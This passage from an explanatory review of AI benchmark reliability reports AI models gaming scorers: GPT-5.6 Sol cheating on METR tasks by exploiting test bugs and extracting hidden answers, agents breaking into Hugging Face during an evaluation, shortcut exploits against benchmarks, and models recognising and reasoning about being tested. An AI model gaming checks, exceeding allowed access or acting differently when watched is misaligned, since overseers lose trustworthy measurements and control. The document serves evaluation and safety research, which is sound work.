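Separating the scorer defeated most published exploits before any patching, which supports Wang and colleagues' diagnosis. But it did little to stop an attacker that could read the scorer's code, and that attacker still succeeded in most attempts after the full loop. Models don't normally see this code during an evaluation, but they may have seen a public benchmark's code in training, so the third row is a reasonable warning about later models.

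Zeng and colleagues also report that Opus 5 could at first exploit 295 tasks across three benchmarks, and that after hardening, 201 of these had no successful attack in three attempts. Three attempts are not many, since an exploit that works 30% of the time would fail all three about a third of the time.

Repairs made by people leave gaps too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes how the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan sampled 100 tasks from the new version and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack each one twice, once with the tests visible and once with them hidden. On 23 tasks, Claude found a patch that passed the tests but failed an additional test that the correct fix passes.

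The best way to check a repair to a benchmark is to execute it. In an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the correct fix. In a run that did not execute the new tests, an LLM judge reported that they had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but executing them afterwards confirmed only one of those repairs.

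### Checklists and other audits

Wang and colleagues turned the eight flaws into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. The questions include whether the scoring code runs outside the model's environment and whether the blank-answer test described earlier has been run. The earlier Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from 2025, covers whether a benchmark's tasks and its way of judging outcomes are valid. According to Wang and colleagues, its creators inspected benchmarks by hand and found that some overestimated performance by up to 100%.

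A checklist is useful while a benchmark is still being designed, when the scorer is easy to move. But someone has to work through it for every benchmark and revision, and the answers don't measure how far a score can be inflated. Most of the 30 questions concern the infrastructure around the tests, so a benchmark could do well on nearly all of them and still accept a patch that fixes only the one case the tests check.

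Other automated audits look mainly for the opposite error, tasks that reject correct work. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models check each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment for contradictions between them. In one task, the instructions asked for chemical formulas while the script looked for drug names. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on a much larger scale.

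| Audit | Coverage | Findings | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Li and colleagues | 10 benchmarks, about 8,600 tasks | Exploits for all 10; 219 suspected flaws | Exploits were run; the scan labels its findings as unverified |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1,968 command-line tasks | 323 hackable (16%) | None in the first 49 flagged environments that people checked |
| Rajan | 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 11 hackable (22%) with one attacker, 58% with a stronger one | 3 of the first attacker's 14 flagged tasks had only correct fixes |
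| Tu and colleagues | 152 tasks in two science benchmarks | 12 defects confirmed by one benchmark's authors; 20 of 24 expert corrections matched on the other | 272 findings on the second benchmark did not exactly match a correction |
| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues | 168 benchmarks, 34,285 tasks | 25.7% with a major issue | In a test on Terminal-Bench 2, 14 of 24 findings matched the maintainers' own fixes |

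The last two rows don't give true false-alarm rates, because a finding that matches no known correction may still be right. When Tu and colleagues sorted through their 272, they judged 24 to be strong candidates, covering five distinct problems. The 25.7% in the last row is based on problems that a model reported, most of which nobody confirmed. Zhong and colleagues found no false alarms in 49 environments, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, if those environments were typical.

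False alarms can also come from the attacker. Rajan found that when Sonnet 5.5 had not seen the correct fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were that fix. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. Rajan also calls a task hackable if a passing patch behaves differently from the official fix on any test input, but some of those patches may be valid alternatives. Counting only differences on cases that the bug report describes lowers the two rates of hackable tasks from 22% to 8% and from 58% to 22%.

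These audits are cheap compared with manual repair. Tu and colleagues paid under $15 to check 50 tasks with five models, and sorted through the unmatched findings in less than an hour. Rajan's three Sonnet 5.5 attack runs on SWE-bench Verified and the checks on their patches cost $14.36 in model fees. Both audits cost about 30 cents a task, while the SWE-bench Pro repair took about half an hour of an engineer's time per task.

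### Exploitable and exploited

A benchmark can have flaws that no current model can find, and models may be able to find flaws that they don't exploit in ordinary use. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, BenchJack, which could read all the code, got a nearly perfect score on the 89 tasks. Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to look for shortcuts without showing them the scorer, and the models succeeded on 13 tasks (15%). Zeng and colleagues give that number as 47 (53%). Both papers report 3,632 successful hacks in total across their audits, so the difference may come from how they counted tasks that appear in several collections.

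Rajan replayed passing runs from eight entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard to see what models submit in practice. The replays covered 22 tasks, most of which Rajan chose because their tests check little of what the instructions require. Only four of the 142 passing results were wrong.

Whether a model finds a flaw depends on what it can see. On one KernelBench task, hackers that could read the scorer's code realised twice that they could slow down the reference program to make their own look faster by comparison. In 49 attempts without access to the code, Gemini 3.1 Pro never tried this.

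Even a capable attacker can miss flaws that a simpler method reveals. On a set of scientific tasks, Rajan gave an agent an hour per task to fool the scorer, and the agent failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan also took the reference answers for 40 tasks, corrupted them by methods such as rescaling numbers or shuffling rows, and submitted them. Five scorers accepted answers they should have rejected. This test needs no language model, and it can find an overly loose tolerance that no attacker has thought to exploit.

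Measuring exploitation is harder, because a wrong answer that passes may be an honest mistake. One of the four wrong results on Terminal-Bench was a sampling program that failed on skewed distributions. This may have been an ordinary bug, which the tests missed because they tried only a normal distribution. The estimate also depends heavily on the standard of proof. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models. About 40% behaved differently from the reference on something the instructions specify, but several rounds of review by models confirmed only 12 patches (0.9%) as wrong. TestJack, a separate audit that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs. Much of the gap between 0.9% and 43.5% may come from the review rules.

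Pass rates on hackable tasks are also inconclusive. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arises because the hackable tasks are easier to pass by any means, right or wrong. When Rajan compared the hackable tasks only with other tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass, the evidence for an additional effect was modest.

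A flaw that models seldom exploit can still do damage if developers train on the benchmark. Rajan examined 873 recorded solutions from the training data of an open coding model, all of which had passed their tests and differed from the official fix. A model reviewer judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong, including one that detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a table. The experiments with trigger words showed that training can amplify a behaviour that earns undeserved reward, provided the model already produces it occasionally. A 1% exploitation rate may therefore be tolerable in a benchmark used only for measurement, but not in one that supplies the reward for training.

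## What has gone wrong in published evaluations

Several well-known evaluations turned out to be faulty after developers had quoted scores from them. How each fault was found also matters, because it limits what we can infer about evaluations that nobody has examined.

### Cheating on METR's software tasks

METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

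| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model tested with the same harness.

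A hypothetical example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose that on 60-hour tasks a model succeeds honestly in 30% of runs, fails in 30% and cheats in 40%. Its success rate is 30% if we count cheating as failure, 50% if we exclude those runs, and 70% if we count cheating as success. If the odds of success halve each time tasks get four times longer, the corresponding time horizons, the task lengths at which the model succeeds half the time, are about 11, 60 and 330 hours. Because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, a moderate change in the success rate changes the time horizon a lot.

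None of the three rules is neutral. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly, but any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. Excluding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long time horizon. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so the model's rank also depends on the scoring rule. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

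METR found the cheating because it was looking for it. It had published a report on reward hacking by frontier models a year earlier, and for this test it could read the model's raw reasoning. In other work described by METR (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. A shortcut that needs no written reasoning would be harder to catch this way.

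An adversarial audit of the tasks could have found both leaks before any model was scored. The hidden source code is an example of the flaw BenchJack lists as answers within reach. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. An evaluator could check this by running the same tasks with different instructions.

In a more serious case from July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

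### Flawed tests in two coding benchmarks

In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found flawed tests that rejected correct answers, though some accounts say the tests accepted wrong ones. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any issue they raised. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

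In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a valid fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem description left out. One of these problems came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the problem description covers only one of them. A further 5.1% had other faults.

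The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. Applying the higher figure to the other 362 problems would be a mistake, because OpenAI chose the 138 audited problems for being hard to pass. That choice probably also excluded problems whose tests accept wrong fixes, since o3 would have passed them every time. METR's maintainers found many of those by reviewing patches that had passed.

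OpenAI started the audit because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were responsible for the remaining failures. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning that Django 4.1 had introduced such a parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model from each of three companies about every problem, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems, and in one case Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's ID.

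In 2024, three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems and OpenAI had kept the best 500, but this review did not prevent any of these flaws. It would have been better to have several engineers fix each bug from its description, without seeing the official fix, and then run the benchmark's tests on their work. Correct fixes that failed would have exposed both kinds of overly strict test.

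OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. In two separate reviews that followed, coding agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken, and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be.

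This time some of the tests were too lenient. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the issue the engineers chose most often was low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass. The figure in the agents' review was 4.1%. Both totals may be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. The maintainers' repair, described in the last section, changed or removed 480 tasks.

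The best model scored higher than these numbers should allow, which OpenAI does not mention. Excluding the tasks with low coverage, the engineers judged 24.7% of the benchmark to be broken, mainly in ways that should make honest work fail. A model that solved every other task would score 75.3%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 36 or so of the tasks it should have failed. It may have guessed from nearby code what the tests required, some of the tasks may be less broken than the engineers thought, or the model may have had access to the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

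As a check, an evaluator could deliberately include a few tasks that nobody can solve from the description. Any pass on these tasks would indicate a leak, a cheat or a faulty scorer.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score reflects how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed for its own models.

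| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and by about 3 in the other, where scores are so close to 100% that there is little room for a difference to appear. A factorial design can detect this kind of strong interaction between reasoning effort and harness.

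OpenAI had noticed the effect two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled the company, since the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Staff read through its attempts and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

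Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare all models through the same minimal interface, and the other harness to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The mistake was comparing scores across the two. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the developer's harness with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard one. Of that 92-point difference, 55 points remain when both models use the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness. Most of the difference therefore comes from the model, and TNW's headline overstates the harness's effect.

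Varying the harness in a grid like Parupudi's would have revealed the problem before the first scores came out. Reading a single long run to see what earlier information was still available to the model at its fiftieth move would also have revealed it.

### Leaderboards as best-of-n

A company that tests many variants of a model on a leaderboard and publishes the best is doing best-of-n selection, with the leaderboard as the scorer. The best-documented example is on Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test variants privately and choose which one to make public. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10 between January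 and March 2025.

If the 27 variants were equally good, their scores would differ only by sampling error. The table shows how many standard errors above the true level the highest score would be, on average.

| Variants tested | 2 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the best score | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

To convert this into Arena points, we need the standard error, which depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a 95% interval of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 such entries would score about 21 points too high on average. Four other models ranked between the two copies, so an excess of that size can move a model up several places.

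LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the two intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is correct, because the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 15 points and the gap is only 17. But a developer who publishes the higher score benefits from the noise whether or not the gap is significant.

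LMArena also puts the effect of private testing at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. We can check whether this is plausible. On the Arena's scale, 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of log-odds is 400/log 10, or about 174 points. With m votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of the log-odds is 2/√m. This gives

standard error ≈ 347/√m points

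With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6.3 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high, so LMArena's estimate is reasonable for that many votes. The 21-point figure comes from a model with wider intervals, which would correspond to only about 1,100 votes.

Singh and colleagues' simulations produced much larger effects. The text of their paper gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points from 10. LMArena complains that they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. The two results require standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points, well above the sampling error in either calculation. Gains that large are possible only if voters really do prefer some variants to others.

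Real variants do seem to differ. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that fresh votes after release soon remove any luck from the model's score. Fresh votes address the regressional part of the problem but not the rest, because votes are still a proxy. If one variant wins votes by being more flattering or better formatted, new votes from similar visitors will confirm its lead without showing that it is more useful.

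Singh and colleagues offer some evidence that developers can tailor a model to the Arena. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark drawn from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that this benchmark has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge instead of human voters, so the gain may not carry over to the Arena itself.

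Both sides have a stake in the argument, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on it. They also disagree about whether access to private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs and believe that only some developers knew about the option, while LMArena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and applies to everyone. LMArena's first reply stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison was unimpressed, noting that the company can use the private scores to decide which model to release.

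LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. This may not be enough. If LMArena pools those votes with 2,000 from the private test, half the inflation from luck remains, which is about 8 points for the best of 27 models. Counting only votes cast after release would remove all of it. A developer that tested exactly ten models would also avoid the label, even though the best one's score would be expected to be 1.5 standard errors too high.

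The practice came to light after Cohere noticed that its model was appearing in fewer comparisons than expected and asked the organisers why. Singh and colleagues later entered the same model twice, a test that would have shown at any time how much a second try can raise a score. Readers could correct for luck themselves if leaderboards published the number of variants each developer had tested.

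### Wrong answer keys and a suspected leak

Some faults are much simpler, such as wrong answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. They looked for questions on which the models gave the same answer as one another but a different answer from the key. They found 69. The key was wrong in 63 of these, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

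The method found wrong answer keys for 1.2% of the questions, which matters little unless models score close to 100%. The true share could be higher, because the method cannot find a wrong key if the models make the same mistake as the key or have memorised it. Still, anyone with access to several good models could run this check before releasing a benchmark.

An accusation from October 2026 is much harder to assess. Artificial Analysis keeps about 5,400 of the 6,000 questions in its AA-Omniscience benchmark private. But it tested the Chinese company MiniMax's M3 model on MiniMax's own servers, so MiniMax could have seen every prompt. According to TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa*, a pseudonymous user suspects that MiniMax saved the questions and trained its next model, M3.1 Flash, on them. The user edited one question so that its correct answer changed, and reported that M3.1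 Flash still gave the old answer while every other model tested adapted.

Nobody has confirmed the accusation, and this evidence is weak. It concerns one question, which was among the 600 public ones, so MiniMax could have trained on it without intercepting anything. A better test would compare the model's accuracy on private questions that had passed through MiniMax's servers with its accuracy on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model did much better on the old questions, and models from other companies did not, a leak would be the likely explanation.

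### Why incidents give no failure rate

In nearly all these cases, somebody investigated because something seemed wrong. OpenAI investigated SWE-bench Verified when progress stalled and ARC-AGI-3 when its model did badly. It says a low score on a public benchmark had surprised it before, and that it traced the score to a harness that also dropped the model's reasoning. A developer has much more reason to question a score that seems too low than one that seems too high.

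Suppose 100 evaluations have a fault that lowers scores, and another 100 have one that raises them. If people investigate half of the first group but only 5% of the second, we will hear about 50 faults that lower scores and five that raise them. We might conclude that benchmark scores are usually too low, even though the two kinds of fault are equally common. We also couldn't calculate a failure rate from the 55 known cases, because we wouldn't know how many evaluations are sound.

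Hindsight is another problem, because a test that would have caught a fault is easy to name once the fault is known. SWE-bench Verified used expert review, which was a sensible choice among many possible checks on a limited budget and removed many bad problems.

Researchers can measure how often models cheat by designing scenarios in which cheating is possible and counting the cases. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* covers one such benchmark, CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Grok reached 78%. A tracker from the security company Gray Swan gives different numbers. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 4.1% for Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios.

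Both sources show Opus 5.5 cheating far less than Grok, but Opus's rate is nearly three times as high in one as in the other. Each rate depends on which scenarios the designers thought of and how tempting they made them. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. To estimate the rate in a particular pipeline, an evaluator needs a random sample of its own runs, just as when correcting for a judge's errors.

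## Predicting rare failures from small tests

A failure that happens once in a million uses will almost never appear in a test of a few thousand answers, but a popular model could produce it every day. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much a test with no failures rules out, and whether they could learn more from the same queries.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and an evaluator sees no failures in n independent trials. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. Since log 20 is about 3,

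upper bound ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering that upper bound to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion trials without a failure.

The bound depends on the judge detecting every failure. If the judge detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound also depends on the trials being a random sample of real use. Running 100 prompts 100 times each gives much less information about other prompts than running 10,000 different prompts once each.

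### Extrapolating from near misses

A query that a model refuses today may get a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures that no test has produced yet. Their method has five steps:

1. Take m test queries and estimate each one's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
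2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Rank the scores. Roughly a fraction i/(m + 1) of all queries should score above the i-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line, log(fraction above ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. To forecast the worst of n later queries, find the score that one query in n exceeds:

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

Then convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). (The paper prints log n − b, but solving the line before it gives a plus sign.)

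The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the maxima of many distributions approach one of three forms. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the upper tail shrinks exponentially, so its logarithm is a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel form by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models. The analogy is a reason to try this form, but it doesn't prove that the form applies.

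For example, an evaluator might test 1,000 queries and fit a line that gives the worst query in 100 a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁴. Then a is about −3.32 and b is about −14.28. Each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent in the worst query's probability.

| Queries (n) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 10% | 32% |
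| Source | test | test | forecast | forecast | forecast |

If the evaluator had sampled only one answer per query, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. But the forecast is sensitive to small changes in the line. If the line had passed through 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴ at 1,000 queries, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 1% instead of 10%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

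Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on misuse and misaligned actions. For misuse, they had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For misaligned actions, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual worst case.

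On misuse, the tail method's forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The tail method came within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. Its forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal curve. On the multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities were larger, the tail method's average error was 5 percentage points.

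Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5, but they extended only to 10,000 queries. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% later, the method predicted the rise 75% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often the method would predict a rise that doesn't happen.

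None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, which on that plot is twice the longest range they tested.

### Cheaper estimates of each query's risk

Sampling whole answers is expensive when harmful ones are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by

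probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to give some harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This check left out queries that had no harmful answers in 10,000 plain samples, so it does not cover the smallest estimates, some of which are around 10⁻¹². The method requires access to the model's weights.

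Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when they took only its most likely answer, but to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers per query. Some of this increase may come from false flags, because the judge, StrongREJECT, had 10,000 chances per query to wrongly flag an answer. In the audit of attacked models, most of the labelled StrongREJECT flags were wrong.

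*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of rare behaviour from a model's replies alone. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce an answer above some length, and 10% of those produce one above a greater length, then 1% of all prompts reach the greater length. The method searches near prompts that have already passed each level, so it needs as few as 200 evaluations. However, a program builds these prompts from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

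An estimate can be too high or too low, and one error may matter more than the other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that the best method depends on how heavily each error is penalized. Under one common loss function, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. In the paper's experiments on small models, a method that tended to overestimate could score best under penalties like these, while a less biased method often scored best when both errors were penalized equally.

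### Missing kinds of query and curved tails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism of the tail method. It identifies two assumptions behind the straight line: that the test queries include the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures, and that the tail stays straight out to the volume of interest.

The first assumption can fail even when the test is a fair random sample. In the paper's example, one prompt in a hundred million is of a kind that will probably get a chat model to grant a forbidden request. A test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while ten billion uses would include about a hundred. If the test misses them, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast is too low. Fitting the line differently would not help, because the test scores contain no information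 about the missing kind.

The second assumption fails if the tail curves. As with heavy-tailed reward errors, the forecast's accuracy depends on the tail's shape beyond the data. The forecast is too low if the highest scores grow faster than the line and too high if they grow more slowly.

Even when the tail is perfectly straight, forecasts have random error and usually a bias. The method treats the highest of m scores as a one-in-(m + 1) event, but averaged on a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.8 times rarer than that. This makes the fitted line too steep and the forecasts too high, which could explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts overshot more often than they undershot.

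Schwarzer and Niekum found the opposite error on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others, so a forecast can fail badly even when it extrapolates to only about eight times as many prompts.

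They propose fine-tuning the model until its tail follows the line. On the toxic prompts, a light version of this training cut the squared forecast error to about a third and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. But training against a risk score puts optimization pressure on that score, so Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

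Small changes in wording can also make test queries unrepresentative. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each harmful query 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in eight million to 28%. They also report that estimates from 30% of the reworded queries predicted the worst case among the other 70%. This is weak evidence about new queries because a random split puts versions of nearly every original question in both groups. The second group is also only about twice as large as the first.

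### Users who keep trying

A forecast for n random queries doesn't apply to someone who searches for a query that causes the failure. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse forecasts to adversaries who do not adapt. Once somebody finds a one-in-a-hundred-million prompt and posts it online, it is no longer rare because other people can copy it.

Repeated attempts raise the risk of a successful attack, even without a clever search. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) predicts the success rate over many attempts from a few attempts per query. The method assumes that the chance of success on a single attempt varies across queries according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The share of queries for which all N attempts fail then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). With α = 0.5 and β = 24.5, for example, 2%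 of first attempts succeed, but at least one attempt succeeds for 56% of queries within 100 attempts and for 85% within 1,000. If every query had the same 2% chance per attempt, the share would reach 87% within 100. An evaluator who assumes equal chances will therefore overestimate the risk from repeated attempts, while one who reports only the first attempt will greatly underestimate it.

### Models that recognise tests

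Extrapolation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also counted how often GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded, which they call metagaming.

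| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29% |

GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and a newer one may recognise more or less. The middle column also measures what the model can tell when asked, not what it notices while working. In the tests for scheming, the model's reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

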